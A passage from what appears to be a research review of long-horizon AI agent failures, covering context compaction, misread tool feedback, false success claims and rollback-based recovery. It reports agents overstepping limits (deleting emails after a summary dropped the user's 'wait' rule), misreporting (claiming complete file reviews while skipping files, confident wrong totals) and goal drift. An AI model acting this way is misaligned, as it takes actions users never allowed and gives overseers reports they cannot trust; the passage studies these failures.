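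They also examined failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. About 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do better, so these percentages are much weaker evidence than the controlled test.

### Models that reason before answering

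Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues switched reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

They offer two possible explanations. One is that developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken the habit of continuing whatever pattern is in the context. The other is that the harness removes the model's thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits both explanations.

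Simpler fixes worked less well. Asking Google's Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Asking them to recheck their total each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, and rollback also works by removing contaminated history. Deletion is safe in this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. The company's migration agent still needed information from its first day, so deleting that history would have done more harm.

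A separate test measured how many steps a model can execute in one go. The researchers gave the model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, these scores would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These last four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

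Later work shows that reasoning protects against some wrong text better than others. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two failed attempts at the same problem, and told them to check each attempt before solving it themselves. These are the results on ten hard questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

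| | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the model family that did not show self-conditioning in the word task. The results may differ because the context in that task held only a list of totals from earlier turns, while here it held a full but incorrect worked solution to the problem the model had to solve. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their scores on most tasks. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong attempt than the solutions they produced from scratch were.

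GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points, which could be noise with ten questions. On the 2025 competition, GPT-5 lost about six. The attempts came from other models, so this isn't quite a test of a model reading its own mistakes. But an agent is in a similar situation when its harness keeps a failed plan in the context while it tries again.

Errors can also spread within a single stretch of reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes how later steps reuse a wrong value, and how apparent corrections often change the wording but keep the value. However, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as models without reasoning on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. They recovered less often than models without reasoning on LogiQA2, which depends more on recognising patterns.

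Training therefore seems able to greatly reduce self-conditioning. The leading models of 2025 were already much less sensitive to incorrect text than small open models.

### How information disappears

An agent can lose state in several ways. Suppose the first message of the database migration contains the finance team's rule about disputed records.

The rule may still be in the context but have no effect. After 300 tool calls, perhaps 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of tool output follow it, and the model has to pick it out when it applies.

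Compaction can remove the rule, because the model that writes the summary has to guess which details later steps will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains why some guesses must fail. If $C(H)$ is the summary of a history $H$, two different histories can have the same summary:

$$H_1 \ne H_2, \qquad C(H_1) = C(H_2)$$

Suppose finance excluded the disputed records in $H_1$ but not in $H_2$. If both summaries contain only "140 of 400 batches copied", the agent can't tell from its context whether the records were excluded. The harness may keep the full history in storage, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent works only from the compacted version from then on. The next compaction also starts from that version, so it can't restore a missing detail.

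Finally, the agent may never have written the rule in its notes. Notes in a file survive compaction, but they contain only what the agent chose to record, and they help only if the agent rereads them.

Serval's numbering task shows that irrelevant text can make a model lose count. When Serval inserted unrelated text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but it never went wrong without that text. The model handled the rest of each record about as well as before, so the extra text mainly affected the one value the model had to carry from step to step. In a later test over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the unrelated text, and in none when the text came with an exact reminder.

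Length alone can also do harm. Serval cites 2025 experiments by Du and colleagues in which performance fell even when the added text was only blank space. But Serval's own results come from one small model without reasoning, and the largest models in the word task performed well with 100 turns of correct history.

### What a summary costs

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from compaction alone, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue from the summary. They tested twelve models as the summariser. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

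The test is harsh, because the agent may take only as many further actions as the original run needed. More than nine in ten failures came from running out of actions, and some of those would probably have happened with the full history as well. Comparisons under the same limit are more informative. In some runs the agent continued with neither the history nor a summary:

| Success rate when the run stops at | 25% | 50% | 75% |
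|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, with a summary | 53% | 43% | 35% |
| Web search, with nothing | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Coding, with a summary | 64% | 73% | 86% |
| Coding, with nothing | 67% | 58% | 72% |

A coding agent's changes stay in the files, so more of its work is safe when the interruption comes later, but a search agent's findings exist only in its context, so a later interruption puts more of them at risk. The summary didn't help the coding agent at the earliest stopping point.

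This helps explain why *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage. The agents in the study reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models, and they kept nearly all their work on disk. The researchers triggered compaction at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, and at the highest no more than about twice. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came later. The study used only two to six tasks from each benchmark and ran each setting twice, so it could have missed small losses.

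Salle and colleagues also tried saving the complete history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This kept all the information available, but an agent had to realise that something was missing before it would look for it. No model scored clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24.

Compaction can cause trouble even when the agent can easily look everything up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that keep their data. They took the point just before an agent finished a task and sampled its next action under different versions of the context. The agent ended the task 67% of the time with the full history, 77% with only the most recent messages, cut to 2,000 tokens, and 45% with a summary of the same size. When it didn't end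 the task after a summary, it tended to carry on working. Recent messages show the agent where it is in the task, and a summary can make this less clear even when its facts are right.

Better instructions to the summariser recovered some or all of the loss. MiniMax-M3 solved 86% of AppWorld tasks with the full history, 71% with the summary instructions from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 77% with instructions that Min and colleagues had improved by comparing good and bad summaries. Kimi K2.7 Code solved 83% with the full history, 46% with OpenClaw's instructions and 85% with the improved ones, so it was capable of working from summaries. The history in these runs was summarised at about 4,000 tokens, far below what current models can read, so the losses would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

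### Lost rules and drifting goals

An agent can reread its code, but a rule from the user may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues used program-rebuilding tasks with three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A benchmark that scores only the finished program could fail to detect these losses.

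When compaction drops a user's rule, an agent can go on to break it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those. When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so losing the rule was not the only problem.

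Wang and colleagues also ran a wider test, planting rules in histories of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In one set of agent conversations, summaries kept about 90% of the rules at the shortest length and fewer as the history grew. A separate program that copied rules from the conversation and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%, even at 100,000 tokens. As with the clinic booking page, changing the software fixed most of the problem without changing the model.

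In one inbox session, the summary turned "suggest deletions and wait" into "delete promotional and spam emails", so the agent's goal changed in a single step. Goals can also shift gradually, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and measured how well they kept to it over more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent drifted more when it had to keep adapting over a long period and when something in the environment pushed against the goal, though some drifted far less than others. The researchers found evidence that agents copy patterns from their context more readily as the context grows. If so, goal drift and self-conditioning may partly share a cause, since in both the model follows its own recent behavior instead of its instructions. The study predates the current generation of models.

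### When no error message appears

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents forget without interference, whereas in most of these experiments researchers damaged the context on purpose. The researchers put 14 AI models, all using the same harness, into one shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent controlled a character who had to eat, make tools, build a shelter and explore dungeons. The agents could act directly or write programs that played for them.

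Most agents eventually recovered when the game reported a problem. All the agents that ran out of food found more. All the builders that chose an invalid site eventually found a valid one, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro got 468 rejections along the way. All but one of the agents that lacked materials or lost a fight later made an item or won another fight. The scoring counts only whether an agent recovered, so an agent that changed its plan after one rejection gets the same credit as one that kept guessing until it succeeded.

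The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Ten of them completed the cycle of sowing, harvesting and cooking, but none cooked more than one kind of meal. Twelve filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and most of the agents never got past the first dungeon floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and defeated two bosses.

The shelter is the clearest example. It has 37 pieces, which take hundreds of actions to gather and assemble, and the game displays a counter of pieces built. The same page of the guide explains how to fit a door lock, which requires two units of wood and one of stone and has no counter. Five agents built all 37 pieces. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted a lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on as soon as the counter reached 37. Lin and colleagues think the counter kept agents focused on the main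 job while they lost track of the small extra step.

That is plausible, but two agents out of five is very little evidence, and each model played only once. It's also unclear whether the two agents forgot. They had been told only to read the guide and play, not to fit a lock, and they may have preferred to spend their time on other things. Claude Opus 5.5 finished first overall without building a shelter.

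Even if the agents did forget, we can't tell from the game how it happened. The harness compacted every agent's context throughout, so a summary could have left out the instruction about the lock, or the agent could have ignored an instruction that was still there. A controlled experiment could restart the same runs just after the 37th piece goes in, some with the guide page back in the context and others with a counter for the lock. If agents fitted the lock after rereading the page, they had lost the information. If they fitted it only when the counter appeared, they had the information but needed a prompt to act on it.

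## Experiments on misread feedback, and diagnoses of failed runs

The agents in the survival game usually recovered when the game reported a problem and did worse when it reported nothing. Much of the feedback in real work falls between those two cases, and the agent has to decide whether a tool's result is complete and true, and what caused it. Researchers study mistakes in these judgments by inserting known faults into tool results or by labelling what happened in recordings of failed runs.

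### Four ways to misread feedback

An agent can ignore an error message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, which introduced a benchmark called HORIZON, includes a run in which a shopping agent tried to open a home page and got a browser error. The agent wrote that the address was not accessible, then requested the same address two more times.

An agent can also misidentify the cause of an error. The same paper describes an agent reorganising files while a cloud-sync program renames the folders. The agent gets a "file not found" error, assumes the problem is temporary, and keeps working from the old folder structure.

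A third mistake is to read too much into empty or partial output. One HORIZON agent ran a command that saved a list of files to disk. Such commands print nothing when they work, but the agent took the empty output to mean that there were no files and answered "0". In a test from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the right answer was $48,750.

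Finally, an agent can declare the task finished too early, for example by opening only some of the files it was told to review and reporting that it reviewed them all.

### Catching one's own mistakes

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 dialogues in which a user asks an assistant to do things with 88 software tools. The researchers planted user mistakes in some dialogues and assistant mistakes in others. In the critique task, a model diagnoses the error in someone else's dialogue. In the self-reflection task, the model has to detect and repair an error in its own earlier tool use.

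The 12 models tested reliably spotted the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. Their performance dropped sharply from critique to self-reflection, perhaps partly because self-reflection also requires repairing errors.

Recordings of ordinary runs support the same conclusion. Rahman and colleagues found that when agents noticed their first mistake, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

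Agents do sometimes correct their own errors. In a run printed in *ReflectPO*, a model had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It entered 20,000 in a field that expected dollars, and the tool accepted the number. At the next step, the model detected the error and changed the limit to $2,857.14. But complete repairs were rare. Before special training, Qwen3-8B fixed all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

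Agents can also be better at detecting errors than at repairing them. *ParaRecover* (2026) tests agents that call several tools at once. Models were fairly good at locating an error but poor at revising the plan precisely. Still, more than 89% of the revised plans would have completed the task. The low scores came mostly from redundant calls and further execution errors, so an agent with a poor recovery score can still recover, but wastefully.

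### Faulty tools

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line, and set them 30 tasks that need two to seven tool calls each. In each test run, they made one call go wrong in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, so a retry worked half the time, while others were permanent and the agent had to find another way to get the answer. There were 2,100 runs with a planned fault across four models.

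The final answers give a rough separation of detection from recovery. A correct answer means the agent got past the fault. If it reports that the data is unavailable, it noticed the fault but couldn't get past it. A wrong answer stated as fact suggests that it noticed nothing, or noticed and made something up. (The middle group also includes runs that ended with no answer at all, so it overstates detection somewhat.)

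| Fault | Correct | Reported failure or no result | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Corrupted output | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 78% | 15% |
| Login required | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| Timeout | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Database locked | 55% | 39% | 6% |

Agents almost never got past a refused permission, but they usually said so. They got past incomplete data far more often, but incomplete data also led to the most confident wrong answers. The true figure for incomplete data is probably worse than 38%, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the output contained nothing for it to damage.

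The 7% for refused permissions says more about the test than about the agents. The harness normally blocked them from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4%. (In a real company, someone may have set the restriction on purpose, and an agent that removes it would be causing a different problem.)

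These faults differ in many ways besides what the agent reads, so the study's best evidence about cause comes from a further test in which the same call failed at the same point and only the returned content changed. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

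Kaynar and colleagues call all the confident wrong answers fabrications. That word fits an agent that makes up a number, but not one that correctly adds up half the rows and mistakes them for the full data. This distinction explains why an instruction to be honest worked so unevenly. Telling agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool cut wrong answers from 15% to 6% when permission was denied. It didn't help when data was incomplete (38% before, 40% after), because agents can't disclose missing data they haven't noticed.

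Wrong answers on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52% when agents did not write out their reasoning, presumably because they had no chance to note that a result looked short. Even with written reasoning, agents rarely checked the data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned damaged data again, so agents needed a different check, such as counting the rows.

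The stronger models did better overall. Llama-3.1-8B gave a confident wrong answer in 26% of all runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%, but DeepSeek-V4's rate was 27% in runs with incomplete data. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. But in their analysis, the type of fault explains 6% of the variation in these wrong answers and the model explains 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else, perhaps the individual tasks. None of the four models was a leading one by late 2026, and the rates for current models may be much lower.

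Two other benchmarks showed a similar gap. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it ran and returned bad data. The models again differed widely, with DeepSeek passing 29 of 40 bad-data tests and Llama 13. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37% lower for silent faults than for explicit errors. Because the gap appears across different tasks and designs, it is one of the better-supported findings about agents. A company can reduce the problem without a better model by having its tools make missing data explicit, for example by displaying "showing 500 of 1,000 rows".

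### Claiming to be finished

The last thing an agent has to judge from feedback is whether the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term false success for runs in which the agent reports that it has finished but the software's records show that it hasn't. Among agents that announce when they have finished, false successes made up 76% of failures in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. Reasoning did not prevent them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on a customer-service benchmark, 79%, and its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the task was complete instead of checks.

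*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measured when agents reported success in simulated physical tasks, with 1,000 episodes for each of ten models. Correct reports came within about two steps of reaching the goal. Between 65% and 88% of false reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any object that mattered, so most were not near misses like building a shelter but skipping the lock. The AppWorld agents similarly looked up data, changed nothing, and announced success. They also made more false claims on easy tasks than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if long tasks were degrading their performance.

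Agents sometimes make false claims that contradict what is in their own context. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files with planted defects. In 68% of runs, the agent never opened at least one of the required files. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review, although its own record of actions showed otherwise, or didn't mention the unopened files. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file. This may be closer to a habit of ending with good news than to misreading, since no tool had returned anything ambiguous.

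Stopping early doesn't always involve a false belief either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in about a sixth of 84,540 runs. Confusion about the rules accounted for only 1.6% of the reasons they wrote down, while craving accounted for 37% and weighing costs and benefits for 34%. The researchers had told many of the agents to play a child or someone who craves marshmallows, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents abandon real work.

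### What HORIZON found

Experiments that insert faults show how agents respond to those faults, but researchers have to examine ordinary runs to learn which failures occur on their own.

HORIZON collects 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in four domains: websites, a computer's command line, databases, and a simulated pair of robot arms. On websites and the command line, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini could always solve and made them longer by adding necessary steps in the middle or joining several tasks. The difficulty of the original tasks therefore can't explain a fall in the success rate. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and finally 7% on the longest, and Claude's fell from 96% to 4%.

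An AI judge then labelled the 1,995 failed runs using seven categories. Planning errors, meaning a wrong action or a badly ordered set of steps, were the largest group for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. GPT-5-mini lost information that no longer fitted in its context in 18% of failures, and Claude in 2%. Claude more often missed a change in the environment or misread the environment's response (33% of its failures), or misunderstood the instruction (17%). The share of failures due to planning errors also varied by domain. It was 95% with the robot arms but 37% on the command line.

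The paper's main conclusion is that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. That may be true, but the published figures can't show it because they divide failures by domain and by model, not by task length. Claude's 2% also makes it hard to see memory as a general bottleneck. The totals differ too, since the main text attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together, while the breakdown by model implies about 15%.

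Rahman and colleagues have evidence that the kinds of mistakes agents make shift over the course of a run, though this evidence does not concern task length. Setup mistakes, such as assuming that a program is installed, clustered early. Mistakes in finishing, such as checking the work incorrectly or wrongly declaring it done, were more common in late steps. The share of mistakes that were new rather than consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

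### What the agreement scores mean

HORIZON's labels depend on two scores: 0.61 for agreement between two human experts, and 0.84 between one human and the AI judge. Both are values of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of runs that both labellers put in the same category and $p_e$ is the share they would match on by luck. If luck alone would produce 30% agreement, then 0.61 means that the two experts gave the same label to about 29 of every 40 runs, and 0.84 means about 35 or 36.

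Each score is in fact based on 40 runs, or 2% of the failures. With so few runs, and the same assumption about luck, the first score could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from 0.7 to nearly 1, so we can't conclude that the judge is more consistent than people. The judge's score also comes from a comparison with one person, so it mainly shows that the judge labels runs much as that person does. If a second expert would disagree with that person about a quarter of the time, the expert would disagree with the judge about as often.

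Kappa also measures only consistency. Two labellers who make the same mistake about what caused a failure agree perfectly.

### Why labels are weaker evidence than inserted faults

The first visible error in a recording may be a symptom of an earlier one. In the database migration, a reader would probably notice the merged customer records first and blame the rule for finding duplicates, but the cause was the conversion script, which had swapped the dates of birth.

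Rahman and colleagues designed their labels to deal with this. AgentDebug, an earlier scheme from 2025, sorted errors by the part of the agent they came from, but Rahman and colleagues consider its tasks short or artificial. They had people mark the first mistake in each run on a more realistic set of tasks, and AI judges then decided whether each mistake was fresh or the result of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, were the largest family, at 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were fresh. Mistakes in reasoning were less common, but 69% of them were fresh. A developer who only counted errors would therefore work on the agent's commands, even though the trouble more often began with a false belief several steps earlier.

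HORIZON has a category for small errors that build up over a run, but the judge used it for only 0.1% of command-line failures and for none in the other domains. Since the benchmark tests long tasks, this is more likely due to the labelling than to the agents' behaviour. The paper's written rule for its example runs is to label a failure by its nearest cause, and when small errors add up to a failure, the nearest cause is nearly always something other than the build-up.

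Even a careful search for the first mistake doesn't always find a cause. About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single turning point. They also found that a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. This looks like self-conditioning, but the recordings aren't enough to rule out that those tasks were harder or that a damaged file spoiled the agent's next steps.

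The categories also overlap. HORIZON acknowledges that one run can show forgetting, a false assumption and accumulated errors at once. In two of its examples, an agent reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, strays to the video games page, and keeps going back for information it has already seen. The paper files one example under accumulated errors but explains the other as a loss of working memory.

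Most large studies rely on AI judges to apply the labels, and these judges often make mistakes. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of runs in a computer terminal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of failures in teams of agents where the best method identified the decisive step only 14% of the time. It also notes that the agreement score of 0.88 for MAST, a scheme for labelling such failures, comes from 15 runs, while an AI judge labelled the full set of 1,642. Judging is even harder when an agent wrongly reports success, because judges tend to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task.

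Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges assess 216 of their own runs. The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.58 when they sorted the runs by behaviour, such as looping or drifting from the goal, and 0.91 when they only compared final answers with the known correct ones.

A researcher who inserts a fault knows what it was and when it happened, and can run the same task without it. This provides evidence about cause that labels can't. But because the researcher chose the fault, the results don't show how often such faults occur in real work, and recordings of that work are needed to find out.

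Inserted faults can also mislead researchers who look only at the outcome. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agents had different information. Suppose a tool gives two agents the same false account balance. One later opens a statement showing the true balance but disregards it, while the other never sees anything that contradicts the tool. Both report the false balance. Only the first agent misread its feedback, and a better model might have caught the error. The second would have needed a reason to look further or a correct balance from the tool.

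## Trials of methods for recovering from errors

Testing a fix can show what causes a failure, as deliberately introducing a fault can. Researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without the fix. If a simple fix prevents most of the failures, those failures did not come from a fundamental limit of the model.

### Restoring an earlier state

Zhuang and colleagues tested rollback on 82 engineering assignments, such as removing leaked passwords from a code repository without losing colleagues' work. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and reports only the first one missed. The run ends when the work meets every requirement or the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

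The researchers compared four ways of continuing after a rejected submission. The agent could carry on from where it was, carry on while a small model reviewed every action and blocked any that looked unsafe, start over with a record of its earlier failures, or use the researchers' system, AgentRewind, to return to an earlier point in the run.

| Assignments completed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
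| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a safety reviewer | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rollback | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rollback removed about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failures, so the model already had the skills to finish most of the tasks it had failed. It helped mainly on tasks with long runs. For the mini model, rollback's lead over starting again could be due to chance. The reviewer nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, presumably because it also blocked actions the agent needed.

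In a second test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had got stuck and made two identical copies of each, including the context and files. Both copies received the same advice to try something different, but only one could roll back. Fifteen of the 50 copies with rollback finished the task, compared with four of those without it. This is good evidence that rollback itself helps, though 35 copies with rollback still did not finish.

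A partial rollback can be worse than none. GPT-5.4's success rate was 62.2% when it carried on without a rollback, but 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files. The agent was left working from a context that described an earlier version of the files. When the system restored everything but left out the agent's notes on the failed attempt, the success rate was 51.2%.

In these trials, a program sent the agent a message whenever its work was wrong, so the agent didn't have to notice errors itself. Agents are much worse at noticing errors that produce no message. The runs also had no length limit, so the four methods may have used different amounts of computing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, rollback raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

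### One rollback, step by step

One assignment involved Astropy, a software library for astronomy. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the code that reads a type of image file and then catalogue some images. Six of the files were malformed on purpose, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the repaired library would still reject them.

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Using the earlier notation, the checkpoint is

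$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the text the model read and $s_t$ is a snapshot of the files in its workspace. The agent repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting. With that setting, the program "fixed" the six malformed files by overwriting them with valid images.

The checker rejected the agent's submission, which met eight of the ten requirements. The harness then prompted the agent to choose between repairing the damage and going back to an earlier checkpoint. The agent can request a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what the model did next and which files changed. It chose the checkpoint just before the catalogue program ran. A later checkpoint would have left the files overwritten, and a much earlier one would have lost the library repairs.

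The agent then wrote a note describing what the wrong setting had done. AgentRewind restored the files, removed everything after the checkpoint from the context, and added the note. It recovered the earlier steps from its log without rerunning any commands. The agent ran the catalogue program with the right setting and met all ten requirements.

The same model failed with the other two methods. When it carried on, it tried to recreate the malformed files. The library correctly rejected the new files, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run ended at nine out of ten. When it started over, it got the original files back but lost its repairs, and each of 26 new attempts missed something. The agent with a saved copy could restore the overwritten files, while the agent that carried on could not.

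### When to go back and what to remember

With AgentRewind, the agent itself decides when to roll back, so it may never undo a mistake it hasn't noticed. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, proposed Rollback-Induced Reflection, which gives this decision to a reviewer, a separate call to the same model. The reviewer looks at the run when the agent asks for help, and also after a set number of steps. If it lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of another look as $\rho$, between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

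$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgent case gets another review after four steps and a calm one after eight.

If the run has gone wrong, the model first finds the stretch where the trouble began, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle is absent, to keep as much good work as possible. It carries forward facts about the environment and a history of past attempts, but no claims about the agent's current situation, because a claim such as "the agent is holding a key" may be false after the rollback.

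Yu and colleagues tested this method on household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions (GAIA). DeepSeek-V3's average success rate was 69.4% with the method and 62.9% with the best alternative. For two other models, the method led by about three percentage points.

Among the alternatives to the new method, DeepSeek-V3 did best as a plain agent with no recovery method. GA-Rollback, an older rollback method, lowered its average to 47.7%. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back about 2.9 times per task, compared with 0.9 for the new method. The timing of reviews also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of ScienceWorld tasks with the full new method but 69.0% when reviews came at fixed intervals, even though that version made more reviews and rollbacks. It completed 69.4% with rollback but no lessons, and 70.5% with lessons but no rollback.

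A wrong lesson can make rollback useless. In one failed chore, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and because the game lets it hold only one object, every attempt to take the cloth returned "Nothing happens". The agent recorded that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned it to a point before it took the towel, but it immediately took the towel again, with the false lesson still in its notes. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

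This kind of failure may be common. Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to examine 95 failed runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, it judged that a restored agent would have repeated the error, because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgments. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Restoring an earlier state therefore needs to be combined with a better reading of the evidence.

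### Training agents to recover

A model can also learn to recover. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on two puzzle games and two text worlds. Access to rollback did not help by itself. A version trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, did slightly worse in all four environments when it could return to an earlier state.

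Their method, ReTRAIL, trains the model to leave an unproductive path before it ends in failure. After a rollback, there are several continuations from the same point, and training favours the ones that get further. The model also writes a note about the path it abandoned. The reward for the note is

$$r = v^{+} - v^{-}$$

where $v^{-}$ is the progress made on the abandoned path and $v^{+}$ the progress made after going back, both measured from the same point.

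| Success rate of ReTRAIL | No rollback | Rollback, one attempt | Rollback, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

The middle column shows how much agents gain by leaving a dead end early, because a single attempt ends at the first fatal mistake. The gain is largest in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one careless push can trap a box in a corner permanently.

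Most of the improvement in Minesweeper came from the extra attempts. A player who steps on a mine and then goes back knows where that mine is, and few real tasks offer a similar advantage. The improvement also depended on the model's notes about what it had learned. When Ye and colleagues replaced these notes with the raw record of the abandoned steps, success with three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7%.

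*ReflectPO* trains agents to notice and correct their own deviations without using rollback after training. During training, the software looks for two runs of the same task that begin identically and then diverge, or for a run that keeps repeating itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software then restores the environment to a suitable point, and the agent continues with the hint. If the new ending scores better than the old one, training reinforces the new actions but omits the hint from the text, so the model learns to act without it. Like DAgger, this trains the agent in situations created by its own mistakes.

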